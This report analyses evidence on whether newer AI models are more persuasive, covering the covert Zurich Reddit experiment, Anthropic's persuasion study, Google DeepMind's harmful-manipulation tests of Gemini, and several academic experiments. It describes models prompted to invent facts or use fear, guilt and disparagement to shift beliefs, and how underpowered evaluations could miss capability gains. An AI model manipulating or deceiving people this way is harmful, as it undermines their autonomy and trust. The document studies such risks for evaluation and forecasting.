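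The Zurich figures also have problems. The researchers discarded posts that were later deleted, which left 478 of the original 1,061. If posters who were unmoved by the AI deleted their posts more often, the success rates are too high. The human average includes careless comments. A delta records a change of view at that moment, which may not last. The AI's quick replies could have explained its advantage, but the results held when the researchers controlled for timing.

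After the experiment became public in April 2025, the forum's moderators and users protested that nobody had consented to take part, and the researchers decided not to publish the full study. Only a short abstract remains, with no public dataset to reanalyse. The gap between 17% and 3% is wide enough that modest errors would not erase it, so it is reasonable to believe that models from 2024, with careful selection among drafts, could persuade posters on this forum more often than most of its regular users could. The experiment provides no data point for a trend across generations, because its two best conditions pooled models from three companies and it did not report how each model performed.

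## What do Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's tests show, and how reliable are they?

OpenAI's series ended in early 2025. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also tested successive generations of their own models. Both asked people for their opinions before and after an attempt to persuade them, so they measured changes in opinion, which OpenAI's main test did not. Anthropic found that each generation from Claude 1 to Claude 3 was more persuasive than the last. Google found no significant difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro.

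### Anthropic's rising curve

In April 2024, Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, by Esin Durmus and five colleagues. The researchers looked for subjects on which few people have fixed views, such as online content moderation or ethical rules for space exploration. They chose 28 and wrote two opposing claims about each.

For every claim, three people each wrote an argument of about 250 words, and the researchers promised a bonus to the most persuasive author. Five Claude models wrote arguments of the same length from four prompts. The researchers asked for a case that would win over a sceptic in one prompt, the rhetoric of an expert persuader in another and logical reasoning in a third. In the fourth, the deceptive prompt, they allowed the model to invent facts and sources.

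A participant rated a claim from 1 (completely oppose) to 7 (completely support), read one argument for it and rated it again. Three participants did this for each argument, and 3,832 people took part in the study. A model's score was the average rise in support across its arguments. If each model wrote one argument per prompt for every claim, the average covered 224 arguments and 672 pairs of ratings. (That arithmetic is not Anthropic's.)

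Among the compact models, Claude 3 Haiku scored higher than Claude Instant 1.2. Among the large ones, the score rose from Claude 1.3 to Claude 2 and again to Claude 3 Opus. The human arguments scored highest, though Anthropic found no statistically significant difference between them and Opus's.

Anthropic's results are better evidence of a trend than OpenAI's percentiles because Anthropic tested old and new models the same way in a single study, so a shift like GPT-3.5's unexplained 12-point drop can't distort the comparison. But the trend has only two data points for the compact models and three for the large ones. Anthropic's error bars also show one standard error, about half the width of a 95% margin, so two scores can look separate on its chart when chance could explain the gap.

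Anthropic's control condition was weaker than the one in Ruth's study. The researchers showed people arguments against plain facts, such as the freezing point of water, and opinions barely moved, so careless answering probably didn't cause the shifts on the other claims. Politeness might have, since someone who wants to please the researchers can easily report a new opinion on AI companions but would feel foolish doubting that water freezes at 0°C. Anthropic acknowledged that some participants may have reported larger shifts to seem open to persuasion. If they did so for every model, the scores are too high, but the slope of the trend may still be about right.

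Averaging over four prompts, by contrast, understates what someone misusing a model could achieve, because that person would pick the best prompt available. The deceptive prompt was the most persuasive overall. The prompts' effectiveness also varied by model, so the trend for the most dangerous prompt may have been steeper or flatter than the published one.

Anthropic tried to replace the human participants with models that judged how persuasive an argument was, but the models' scores correlated poorly with people's. Adding each new model to the trend therefore requires another round of human participants, which is slow and expensive for a company that releases several models a year.

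In 2024 Anthropic said it was extending the work from single arguments to conversations. Researchers would have to repeat the original test with later models to continue the 2024 curve beyond Claude 3.

### Gemini 3 Pro against a set of flashcards

Google added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. Two months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) described an experiment with 610 people in the UK, recruited through the online platform Prolific. Some of them discussed a topic with a Gemini model. Google had told the model to persuade them of a particular position and had given it manipulative techniques that it was allowed, but not required, to use. The other participants instead read flashcards with common arguments for or against a position.

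All participants rated their opinion before and after. They then had a chance to act on it, by signing a petition or donating to a relevant cause. Google compared the groups by means of odds ratios. Suppose that 30 of every 100 flashcard readers sign the petition, and 45 of every 100 people who talked with the model. The odds of signing are 30/70, or 0.43, in the first group and 45/55, or 0.82, in the second:

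odds ratio = 0.82 ÷ 0.43 = 1.9

A ratio of 1 would mean the conversation worked no better than the cards. The cards also argue for one side, so the ratio measures what the model adds to an ordinary set of arguments. It can't be converted directly into the attitude shift from Ruth's study.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) explains Google's method in more detail. A participant who starts on the opposite side from the model counts as a success only if they cross the midpoint of the scale, which is 50. Ruth would count, because she went from 40 to 52. A man who went from 5 to 48 would not, although he moved more than three times as far. A participant who starts at 50 or on the model's side counts as a success if they move further in the model's direction. Each participant therefore contributes to only one of the two belief measures,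 so each measure uses only part of the sample.

Google DeepMind found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both did significantly better than the flashcards on most measures, with no significant difference between the two models. The results "did not near alert thresholds", and Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the manipulation CCL. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) adds that safety tests in Deep Think mode, an optional setting for harder problems, gave consistent results.

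Google also measured propensity by counting how often the models used manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. It counted them in conversations from the experiment and in simulated ones where a second chatbot played the user. Versions of Gemini 3 Pro used these cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when instructed to manipulate the user and when simply asked to help the user reach a decision. Google saw no evidence that the extra cues made the newer model more effective.

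In the same round of tests, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, whereas the Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6. The newer model was therefore much more capable but showed no clear gain in manipulation. Perhaps manipulation doesn't improve as fast as general ability, or perhaps the experiment was too small to detect a gain.

### How large a gain could the test have missed?

A study's power is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, and researchers usually plan for 80%. The following calculation is not Google's. It assumes that 30% of the people who talk with the older model take some action, such as signing the petition, and that Google applied the usual 5% standard of significance. For equal groups, the number of people needed per model is roughly

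*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ is the older model's success rate and *p*₂ the newer model's.

Google's report is unclear about how many people talked with each model. It gives a total of 610 participants, but the caption to its results lists 421 people who talked with a model and 189 who read flashcards "for each model", which also adds up to 610. If 610 people took part in the whole experiment, as the stated total suggests, about 210 talked with each of the two models. If Google recruited 610 people separately for each model, as the caption suggests, 421 talked with each.

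| People per model | When this figure would apply | Smallest success rate the test would reliably tell from 30% | Odds ratio between the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 421 | Google recruited 610 people for each model | 39% | 1.5 |
| 210 | The two models shared the 421 people | 43% | 1.8 |
| 105 | The models shared the 421, and a belief measure covered half of them | 49% | 2.2 |
| 2,100 | A larger study, designed to find a modest gain | 34% | 1.2 |

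*Calculated here for 80% power.*

On either reading, Google's experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement. If Gemini 3 Pro had really raised the success rate from 30% to 34%, a comparison with 421 people per model would have found a significant difference about 24% of the time, and one with 210 people per model about 14% of the time. Google used several measures, so it had more than one chance to detect a real gain, but the measures came from the same participants and so were not independent.

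Small gains also add up. An improvement from 30% to 34% is an odds ratio of 1.2, and four such steps would roughly double the odds, since 1.2⁴ is 2.07. If a company compared each model only with its predecessor, using 210 people per model in each comparison, there would be a slightly better than even chance that none of the four comparisons was significant. The company could then truthfully report "no significant uplift" four times, even though the odds had roughly doubled.

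A forecaster can reasonably conclude from this result that manipulative efficacy did not jump between these two models. If Gemini 3 Pro had doubled the odds, even the smaller study would have had about a 93% chance of detecting it on a measure that covered everyone. But it would be wrong to enter the gain as zero. The best input would be the estimated ratio between the two models with its margin of error, because a ratio of 1.2 that might be anything from 0.8 to 1.8 has very different implications from one that is almost certainly close to 1.

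### Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon

Google released its next main model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, three months later. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 on the belief measures relative to a non-AI baseline, the same as Gemini 3 Pro's. Gemini 3.1 Pro also stayed below the alert threshold.

An odds ratio of 3.6 can describe quite different effects. If 30% of flashcard readers changed sides, then about 61% of the people who talked with the model did. If 10% of the readers changed sides, then about 29% of the people who talked with the model did. In both cases the model persuaded a far larger share of people than the cards did, so these results are not evidence that Gemini is a weak persuader.

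The tie between the two models is weak evidence that they are equally persuasive. Each model's published figure is the highest of several noisy estimates, which tends to be too high, and the two figures could come from different measures. The margins of error are also wide. As an illustration with numbers that are not Google's, suppose 105 people talked with the model, 95 read flashcards, and 30% of the flashcard readers changed sides on a belief measure. The 95% interval around an odds ratio of 3.6 would then run from about 2.0 to 6.5. Two models could therefore both score 3.6 even if one was much more effective.

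Because of this uncertainty, Google's buffer between the alert threshold and the CCL has to cover measurement error as well as progress between tests. In a study of that size, a model with a true ratio of 5 could plausibly have scored 3.6.

There are also two reasons to expect little change from Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro. Google built the newer model on the older one, and they were only three months apart. Some other abilities still improved. For example, the average score on a benchmark of AI research tasks rose from 1.04 to 1.27 times a human reference score. Google ran its manipulation test on 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode, so comparing it with the ordinary version of Gemini 3 Pro would mix the effects of a new model and a different setting.

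Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has about 14 pages on harmful manipulation, most of them on the CCL assessment, compared with about three in the Gemini 3 Pro report. Argon belongs to a new generation, so its assessment tests the apparent plateau more strongly than the one for 3.1 Pro did, and it could overturn a forecast based on the three earlier models.

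### More manipulation without more success

Google's broadest published study of manipulation tested one model, Gemini 3 Pro. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India. About a third of the participants in each domain read flashcards, and the rest talked with the model for at least five exchanges. In one conversation condition, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use specific manipulative cues to pursue it. In the other, they gave it the hidden goal without telling it to manipulate, and told it not to deceive people or make up facts.

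The policy experiments ended with a petition and a request for a donation. In the finance experiments, people divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in their own currency, between a steady fund and a riskier one. They could then stake a bonus on their choice. In the health experiments, they chose between two food supplements and could give up part of their bonus for a trial supply. The charities, funds and supplements were fictional, and the researchers told participants this afterwards.

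The model was most effective in finance, where it did better than the flashcards on both belief measures and persuaded more people to stake their bonus. On public policy, it changed more beliefs than the flashcards and got more signatures, but had no significant effect on donations. It was least effective in health. People who already leaned toward the model's position were less likely to strengthen that view after talking with the version not instructed to manipulate than after reading the flashcards.

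Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made the model cautious and repetitive on health. The health flashcards, which served as the baseline, were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they took the form of reviews by other users. A stronger baseline lowers the odds ratio even if the model performs equally well, so the differences between domains partly reflect differences between the flashcards.

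Results also varied by country. Of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US, 22 showed a significant difference. Google's November 2025 comparison of Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro used British participants, petitions and donations. Such results could stay flat across model generations even if newer models became much better at influencing investors in India.

The most useful finding for forecasting is that instructions to manipulate made the model use manipulative cues much more often, but the versions with and without these instructions often had similar effects on people. An AI judge, which the researchers had checked against human annotations, searched the policy conversations for eight kinds of cue. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses with the instructions and 8.8% without them. On public policy, no measure showed a significant difference between the two versions'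 effects.

Individual cues had a mixed relationship with success. People were less likely to change their beliefs when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it disparaged other groups or made them doubt their surroundings. No cue was significantly associated with what people did afterwards. The model may have turned to fear or guilt when a person was already resisting, so these correlations don't prove that such appeals backfire. But they make it hard to predict efficacy from a count of cues.

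That is a setback for forecasters, because a developer can count cues in thousands of simulated conversations overnight with every version of a model, whereas an experiment with people takes much longer. If propensity predicted efficacy, forecasters could have many results a year instead of a few. Propensity also depends heavily on how a company trains its models to behave. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports in its subtitle that GPT and Claude had improved while Gemini had worsened. These changes are in the models' willingness to persuade, not in the efficacy that a misuse threshold concerns.

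The paper calls its main outcome "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulation, because people may have changed their minds in response to honest arguments as well as manipulative cues. Gemini's odds ratios therefore measure persuasion by a model that was free to manipulate, and they don't show how much of the effect came from manipulation.

### What the labs' reports leave out

Google's reports on Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro both state that the model was below the alert threshold for manipulation, but neither gives the threshold as a number. We know only that 3.6 was below it. The threshold could be 4 or 10, and the same trend would reach those values at very different dates. Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of the labs' safety reporting, has asked companies to "report their eval results and explain how they interpret" them. For manipulation, Google has done more to report its results than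 to explain how it interprets them.

The labs also use different tests. Anthropic measured how far people's answers moved on a seven-point scale after they read one short text, while Google used odds ratios after a conversation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also assesses harmful manipulation, using its own method. As more companies test for manipulation, forecasters get more results, but not a longer series of comparable ones. Google's own reports vary in detail. The Gemini 3 Pro report gave several measures for two models, while the Gemini 3.1 Pro card gave a single maximum and referred readers to the older report for details of the tests.

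Developers often test a model before it is finished. Google included the final version of Gemini 3 Pro in its own manipulation experiment, but the outside testers tested an earlier one. Google judged that the two versions did not differ materially in ability. Such judgments are probably right in most cases, but in OpenAI's tests, an update to GPT-4o apparently reversed its ranking against o1-preview.

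Limited elicitation is a bigger concern for a misuse threshold. In the Gemini experiments, Google gave the model instructions and a list of techniques to draw out its ability. A determined propagandist could also generate many replies and send only the best, as the Zurich researchers did, or train a model on successful messages. Akbulut and colleagues recommend future work on highly personalised techniques aimed at vulnerable people, and on audio and video. They did not test whether a model could write material for a wider influence campaign, which is how many real operations would use one. A model could be more dangerous in any of these uses than its odds ratio suggests.

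Outside checks of Gemini 3 Pro have so far measured what the model was willing to write and have not repeated the experiment on people. Independent testers sent it about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and found a low overall rate of overtly harmful responses. Google didn't name the testers. A reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter commented that named testers could at least confirm the basic facts in Google's account when the model came out, even if their full reports took longer.

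Reports can also arrive late. Fortune reported in 2025 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing the model's safety documentation, and that an AI governance expert called the six-page model card that followed "meager". Google denied breaking its commitments and promised a fuller technical report. Its reporting on manipulation has become more detailed since then, but in July 2026 Google DeepMind's frontier safety page still listed a full safety report for only one model, Gemini 3 Pro.

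The labs do some things better than many outside researchers could. An ethics committee within Google DeepMind, chaired by academics from outside the company, approved the manipulation experiments. Participants consented to take part, and in the nine-study project they afterwards watched a video about the experiment and took a quiz to check that they understood it. The users of r/ChangeMyView had no such protection in the Zurich experiment. Both labs also published unflattering results. Google reported a higher rate of manipulative cues in its newer model, and Anthropic reported that its models were most persuasive when they could make things up.

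Both companies have made their work easier to check. Anthropic released its claims, arguments and scores, so anyone can recalculate the trend from Claude 1 to Claude 3. Akbulut and colleagues published their flashcards, tasks and testing procedure. Google DeepMind (2026) says these evaluations are the foundation for how it tests models such as Gemini 3 Pro. An independent group could use the same materials to compare several generations of models from several companies. With about 2,100 people per model, the group could also detect the modest gains that Google's comparison was likely to miss.

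## What do independent experiments show from one generation to the next?

Academic and government researchers have run larger persuasion experiments than the labs have, often testing models from several companies in one study. Their results leave little doubt that current models can change political opinions, and in text chat the models do this better than skilled humans. The evidence that each new generation is more persuasive than the last is much weaker. Few of the experiments tested an older and a newer model from the same company under identical conditions, and changing a model's training or instructions can alter its score by more than a new generation does.

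### Model size and single messages

In *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) measured how persuasion grows with model size. They had 24 language models write 720 messages of roughly 150 to 250 words on ten US political issues, including affirmative action and veterans' healthcare. In April and May 2024, they randomly assigned 25,982 American adults to read a message by a model, a message by a human, or nothing, and then asked their opinion on the issue.

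The researchers measured size by the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model. Most of the models were open-weight, so anyone could download and modify them. The researchers gave the base versions the same training in following instructions, so that one company's better training at this stage wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of size. They also included Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, then among the best commercial models. They assumed that each had 300 billion parameters because the companies hadn't published the number.

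Persuasion rose with the natural logarithm of size, by 1.26 percentage points for each unit. A tenfold increase in parameters is 2.30 such units:

gain per tenfold increase = 1.26 × ln(10) = 1.26 × 2.30 ≈ 2.9 percentage points

The study's slope, converted here to tenfold steps, implies a gain of 2.9 points for each tenfold increase in parameters, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 4.3. Because the curve is logarithmic, each equal gain takes more added parameters than the last. Going from 7 billion parameters to 70 billion takes 63 billion more, and the next 2.9 points take another 630 billion. At the top of the range, the differences were too small to detect. Neither Claude 3 Opus nor GPT-4 Turbo was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, and no model was significantly more persuasive than the human messages.

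Hackenburg and his co-authors estimated a ceiling of about 12 points for messages of this kind. A logarithmic curve rises ever more slowly but never stops, so the estimate depends on their explanation of why larger models did better. They scored the messages for length, reading difficulty, moral and emotional language, and task completion, which required only that a message be legible, stay on topic and argue for the assigned side. Only task completion reliably predicted persuasion. Models that averaged 2 or less out of 3 persuaded nobody, and once the researchers adjusted for this score, size no longer had a significant effect. The best models already had perfect scores, so they could not improve further by writing more coherently.

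If this explanation is right, much of the trend came from small models that could not do the assignment, and the trend is little help in predicting what happens once every model can. But the researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, and model size and task completion rose together in their sample, so their effects are hard to separate. The explanation also fits poorly with Anthropic's rising curve, since Claude 1.3 and Claude 2 could presumably already write 250 coherent words arguing the assigned side. Hackenburg and colleagues expected that models trained specifically to persuade might exceed the ceiling, and later experiments with conversations have produced average shifts slightly above it.

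### Training and instructions in conversation

Hackenburg also led a much larger study of conversations, which *Science* published in 2025. It came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and several universities. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* describes the study's three experiments, which involved more than 76,000 participants, 19 models and over 700 political issues.

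Larger models were again more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computation used to train them. That looks like barely half of the 2.9 points in the earlier study, but the two figures count different things. Developers who make a model ten times larger often also train it on about ten times as much text, which takes roughly a hundred times the computation. On that assumption, 1.6 points per tenfold increase in computation corresponds to 3.2 points per tenfold increase in parameters, close to the older estimate. (This comparison appears in neither study, and many of the models did not follow the rule exactly.)

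Other changes to a model raised persuasiveness more. Post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from a huge body of text, raised it by as much as 51%, in part by teaching a second model to pick the most promising of several candidate replies. Instructions to the model raised it by as much as 27%. For a model that shifts opinion by 8 points, a 51% improvement adds about 4 points. At 1.6 points per tenfold increase in training computation, the same gain would otherwise take about 350 times as much computation. These are the largest gains the researchers found, so a typical improvement would be smaller.

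The most effective instruction was a paragraph telling the model to concentrate on giving information. It produced shifts 2.26 points larger than a plain request to persuade did, a bigger gain than a tenfold increase in computation produced. The methods that raised persuasiveness also tended to lower accuracy, based on a check of 466,769 factual claims from the conversations.

This makes it harder to forecast persuasion from general progress. Companies improve models partly by using more computation, in fairly predictable amounts. But they also revise their post-training with each release, usually for reasons unrelated to persuasion. One revision could raise or lower a persuasion score by more than several years of growth in model size would change it.

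Further training can also make an old model more persuasive after its release. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) started with an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that had been modified to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to write persuasively, so they first trained it on conspiracy websites. They then trained it on the arguments Anthropic released with its 2024 study. Among 835 American participants, this second round of training increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations over conspiracy training alone. A third round, in which the model learned from pairs of stronger and weaker arguments, added almost nothing.

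That is a good reason to be wary of treating a release date as a measure of persuasive ability, but the experiment doesn't show how much such training can improve persuasion. Its baseline model had been trained on conspiracy pages, so part of the gain may have come from undoing the harm done by that training. GPT-4 did no better than a neutral text in this experiment, which is hard to reconcile with the other studies described here and suggests that the test was not very sensitive.

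### Grok 4 as an anchor between two studies

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, came closest to a direct comparison of generations. They ran two experiments with 19,145 American participants in total, and concluded that recent gains in general ability had made the models substantially more persuasive. In August 2025 they tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4. In November they replaced the first three with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, and kept Grok 4.

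The chatbots argued about two proposals, a federal minimum wage of $15 an hour and lower, in-state college fees for illegal immigrants. Participants answered on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted how many ended up on the chatbot's side. An effect of 10 points means that ten more people in every hundred took that side than in a placebo group, most of whom had watched an unrelated video. This is a different unit from the attitude shift in Ruth's study.

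Part of the evidence that chatbots have become more persuasive comes from comparing them with campaign videos. In an earlier study by much the same team, a chatbot and a short campaign video were about equally persuasive. In August 2025, the four newer chatbots raised support for the immigration proposal by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a video. If the videos in the two studies were about equally persuasive, the chatbots have improved considerably.

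But this human standard is not very steady. A technical fault left the minimum-wage video blank in August, so the researchers used its effect from the earlier study instead. Reweighting the older sample to resemble the new one lowered that effect from 9.7 points to 5.9. The chatbots' lead is also over a much shorter form of persuasion, since a video lasted 30 to 60 seconds while the chatbots had several minutes and about 600 words.

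The models' general ability also did not predict how they ranked in persuasiveness. When xAI released Grok 4, it reported a score of 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge. That was about twice the score of OpenAI's o3. Yet Grok 4 was among the least persuasive models in the first experiment and the least persuasive in the second, while Claude was the most persuasive in both.

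Grok 4 was tested in both experiments, so it can serve as an anchor model. Its effect when arguing against the higher minimum wage was 12.7 points in August and 10.2 in November, although it was nominally the same model. A forecaster who compared raw scores across the two experiments would confuse changes like this with progress. Comparing each model with Grok 4 in the same experiment removes the influence of anything that affected all the models equally.

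On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4 led Grok 4 by 3.2 points in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 led it by 6.0 in November. The lead therefore grew by 2.8 points. Each of the four scores has a standard error, and together they give

standard error of the change = √(1.2² + 1.1² + 1.4² + 1.4²) ≈ 2.6 percentage points

A change of 2.8 points with a standard error of 2.6 could easily be chance. We calculated these figures and made the table below from the scores that Chen and colleagues published, treating the scores as independent. This slightly overstates the standard error because the models in each experiment shared a placebo group.

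In August, the chatbots all argued against the higher minimum wage and for the immigration proposal. In November, they argued against whatever the participant believed, so Claude's 6.0-point lead on the minimum wage combines both sides of that debate. The table uses only the November conversations in which the models argued the same side as in August. In those conversations, Claude's lead on the minimum wage is still 6.0 points.

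| Older and newer model | Side the models argued | Older model's lead over Grok 4 | Newer model's lead over Grok 4 | Change | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 | Against the higher minimum wage | 3.2 | 6.0 | +2.8 | 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 | For the immigration proposal | 3.6 | 12.3 | +8.7 | 3.7 |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-5 | Against the higher minimum wage | −1.0 | 3.8 | +4.8 | 2.7 |
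| GPT-4.1, GPT-5 | For the immigration proposal | 0.2 | 3.4 | +3.2 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 | Against the higher minimum wage | 1.4 | 3.2 | +1.8 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 | For the immigration proposal | 2.1 | 6.1 | +4.0 | 3.6 |

*All figures are in percentage points.*

All six changes are positive, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because every row uses Grok 4's score. If Grok 4 happened to do badly in November, or if xAI had altered it since August, all three companies would seem to have improved. OpenAI's tests showed that updating a model without changing its name can change its results considerably.

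Only Claude's gain on immigration is more than twice its standard error. But the August sample included people who already supported the immigration proposal and could not be won over, while the November conversations about it involved only opponents. Having more people to convert can widen the gap between any two models. The ratio of their effects is less sensitive to this. Claude's effect was 1.2 times Grok 4's in August and 1.6 times in November, a change just under twice its standard error. On the minimum wage, Claude's lead on the full five-point scale barely changed, going from 0.12 to 0.15 points.

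Newer models may have gained a few points over Grok 4 in these experiments, but most of the rows are also compatible with no gain. The Gemini comparison is doubtful for another reason. Flash is Google's name for its smaller and faster models, so an apparent gain between generations could come from an increase in model size.

Differences in the chatbots' instructions make the trend even less clear. Chen and his co-authors gave half of the chatbots a plain request to persuade and the other half the information prompt from the *Science* study. The information prompt made Claude and Grok 4 more persuasive in both experiments but made OpenAI's models much less persuasive. GPT-5 had an effect of 20.4 points with the plain prompt and 11.0 with the information prompt. This 9.4-point difference is larger than the 6.9-point gap between the best and worst models in November.

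| Prompt | GPT-4.1's lead over Grok 4 | GPT-5's lead over Grok 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request to persuade | 2.3 | 10.0 | +7.7 |
| Information prompt | −2.9 | −2.7 | +0.2 |

*Calculated here in percentage points, from scores that combine both issues. The standard error of the change is about 5 points in each row.*

OpenAI's new generation seems to have been much more persuasive than the previous one with the plain prompt, but it was no more persuasive with the information prompt. Both estimates are imprecise, though an evaluator who chose one prompt in advance and used only that one would have drawn a very different trend line depending on the choice.

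To look for the reason, Chen and his co-authors had GPT-5.2 rate transcripts of 4,790 conversations for the chatbot's use of ten strategies. Attitudes shifted most in conversations where the chatbot urged people to do something, such as sign a petition or call a representative, and GPT-5 did this unusually often with the plain prompt. Named sources and numbers had no clear association with attitude change. A chatbot may have suggested a petition because the person was already changing their mind, so the ratings can't show that the suggestion caused the change.

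### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models with people who had a reason to win, whereas the experiments described so far mostly compared models with messages, videos or one another. The team, mainly from AISI and the University of Oxford, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 Prolific participants, held between October 2025 and May 2026. It released the results in June 2026 and later revised them to add a follow-up survey.

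The first three of the four studies measured attitude shifts as Ruth's study did, but the persuader in the text chats was either an AI or a human. The chats covered ten British policy positions, including keeping the monarchy, raising the state pension age and banning social media for under-16s. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a machine. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

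| Human persuaders | How they were chosen or prepared | Humans' attitude shift | AI's lead | AI's attitude shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | No preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 | 12.9 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Top performers among 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 | 12.8 |
| 56 elite debaters | Semifinalists or better in major international contests, with about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 | 12.9 |
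| 43 of the same debaters | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 | 13.8 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 | 5.9 | 12.8 |

*All figures are in percentage points. The last column adds the two before it and is calculated here.*

The best human persuaders in most groups could win up to £1,000, and the debaters, four of them world champions, chose the policy positions they expected to argue best. The researchers also estimated a separate score for each human persuader in the first two studies, counting the coached debaters twice, and none of the 318 scores was above the AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with humans, depending on the group.

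Coaching did not change this. The debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterward, they wrote longer messages and made about 54% more factual claims, but their gain of 1.0 point could have been due to chance.

The gap did close when the AI's replies were made as short and slow as the debaters'. The debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, whereas the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. In the second study, the researchers made some of the AIs write about 51 words and take about 92 seconds per reply. These AIs were about as persuasive as the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6). They kept people talking for about as many turns as the unrestricted AIs did, so shorter conversations don't explain the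 lost advantage.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of the AI's advantage to the amount of information it delivers. Unrestricted AIs made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for restricted ones. The logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion across the human and AI groups. Participants who talked with a restricted AI rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less. Their ratings of warmth and enjoyment were also lower, but by only about half as much.

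The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. If 1.6 extra claims were a 54% increase, the coached debaters went from about 3 claims per conversation to about 4.6. The restricted AIs made more than twice as many and did no better, so the debaters were more effective per claim. The result also seems to conflict with Chen, Kalla and Le's finding that sources and numbers had no clear association with attitude change. Both analyses could be right, because Hackenburg's team compared group averages, whereas Chen's compared individual conversations, where a chatbot may offer more evidence when a person resists.

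The importance of speed explains why even a fairly old model can beat a world champion at arguing by text chat. It also removes one reason to expect steady gains across generations, because ChatGPT-4o could already write faster than anyone could read. Later models may find better facts or choose them more carefully, but they can't gain much more from writing faster.

The contest also suited the AI in some respects. The researchers disabled pasting, so the humans could not use prepared text, and did not let them type while waiting for a reply. Everyone was a stranger communicating in writing, so canvassers could not use their voices, faces or local reputations. The results show that AI is the better persuader in text chat under these rules, but not whether it is more persuasive in general or whether a model could match the "country-wide change agent" in OpenAI's old definition of High.

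### Did the newer models in the study do better?

Six models served as persuaders across the studies: Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6 from Anthropic, ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, Grok 4.20, and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Older and newer models argued the same ten positions on the same platform, which is the kind of material a forecaster needs.

There is some evidence that Anthropic's models have become more persuasive. The researchers chose Opus 4.6 for their last study because it had consistently performed best in the earlier ones, ahead of Opus 4.1. But ranking first of six models doesn't show how large its lead was, or whether GPT-5.4 beat ChatGPT-4o.

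The averages for all the AIs together show no progress. The follow-up survey went out in September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversations in the first two studies and five months after those in the third. The first two therefore took place largely around November 2025 and the third around April 2026. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 came out in early 2026, so they can have played little part before the third study. Yet the AIs shifted attitudes by 12.9 points in the first study, 13.8 in the second and 12.8 in the third. (This dating is an inference made here.)

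The average could have stayed flat even if Opus 4.6 improved on its predecessor, because another new model could have done worse than the one it replaced. The study could also have missed a change of about a point, since its estimates of the AI's lead over humans had margins of error of about 1.5 points. But the newer models were clearly not 5 or 10 points more persuasive than the older ones.

The prompt may also have affected the ranking. In the first three studies, every model received the information prompt. Chen, Kalla and Le had found that this prompt helped Claude and hurt GPT-5. If it also hurt GPT-5.4, the experiment would have understated what that model could do with better instructions, and Opus 4.6 would have ranked first partly because the prompt suited it.

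### Donations, and what remained months later

The fourth study measured behaviour. Participants had a £1 bonus and, after a conversation with Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, could give any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a British firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

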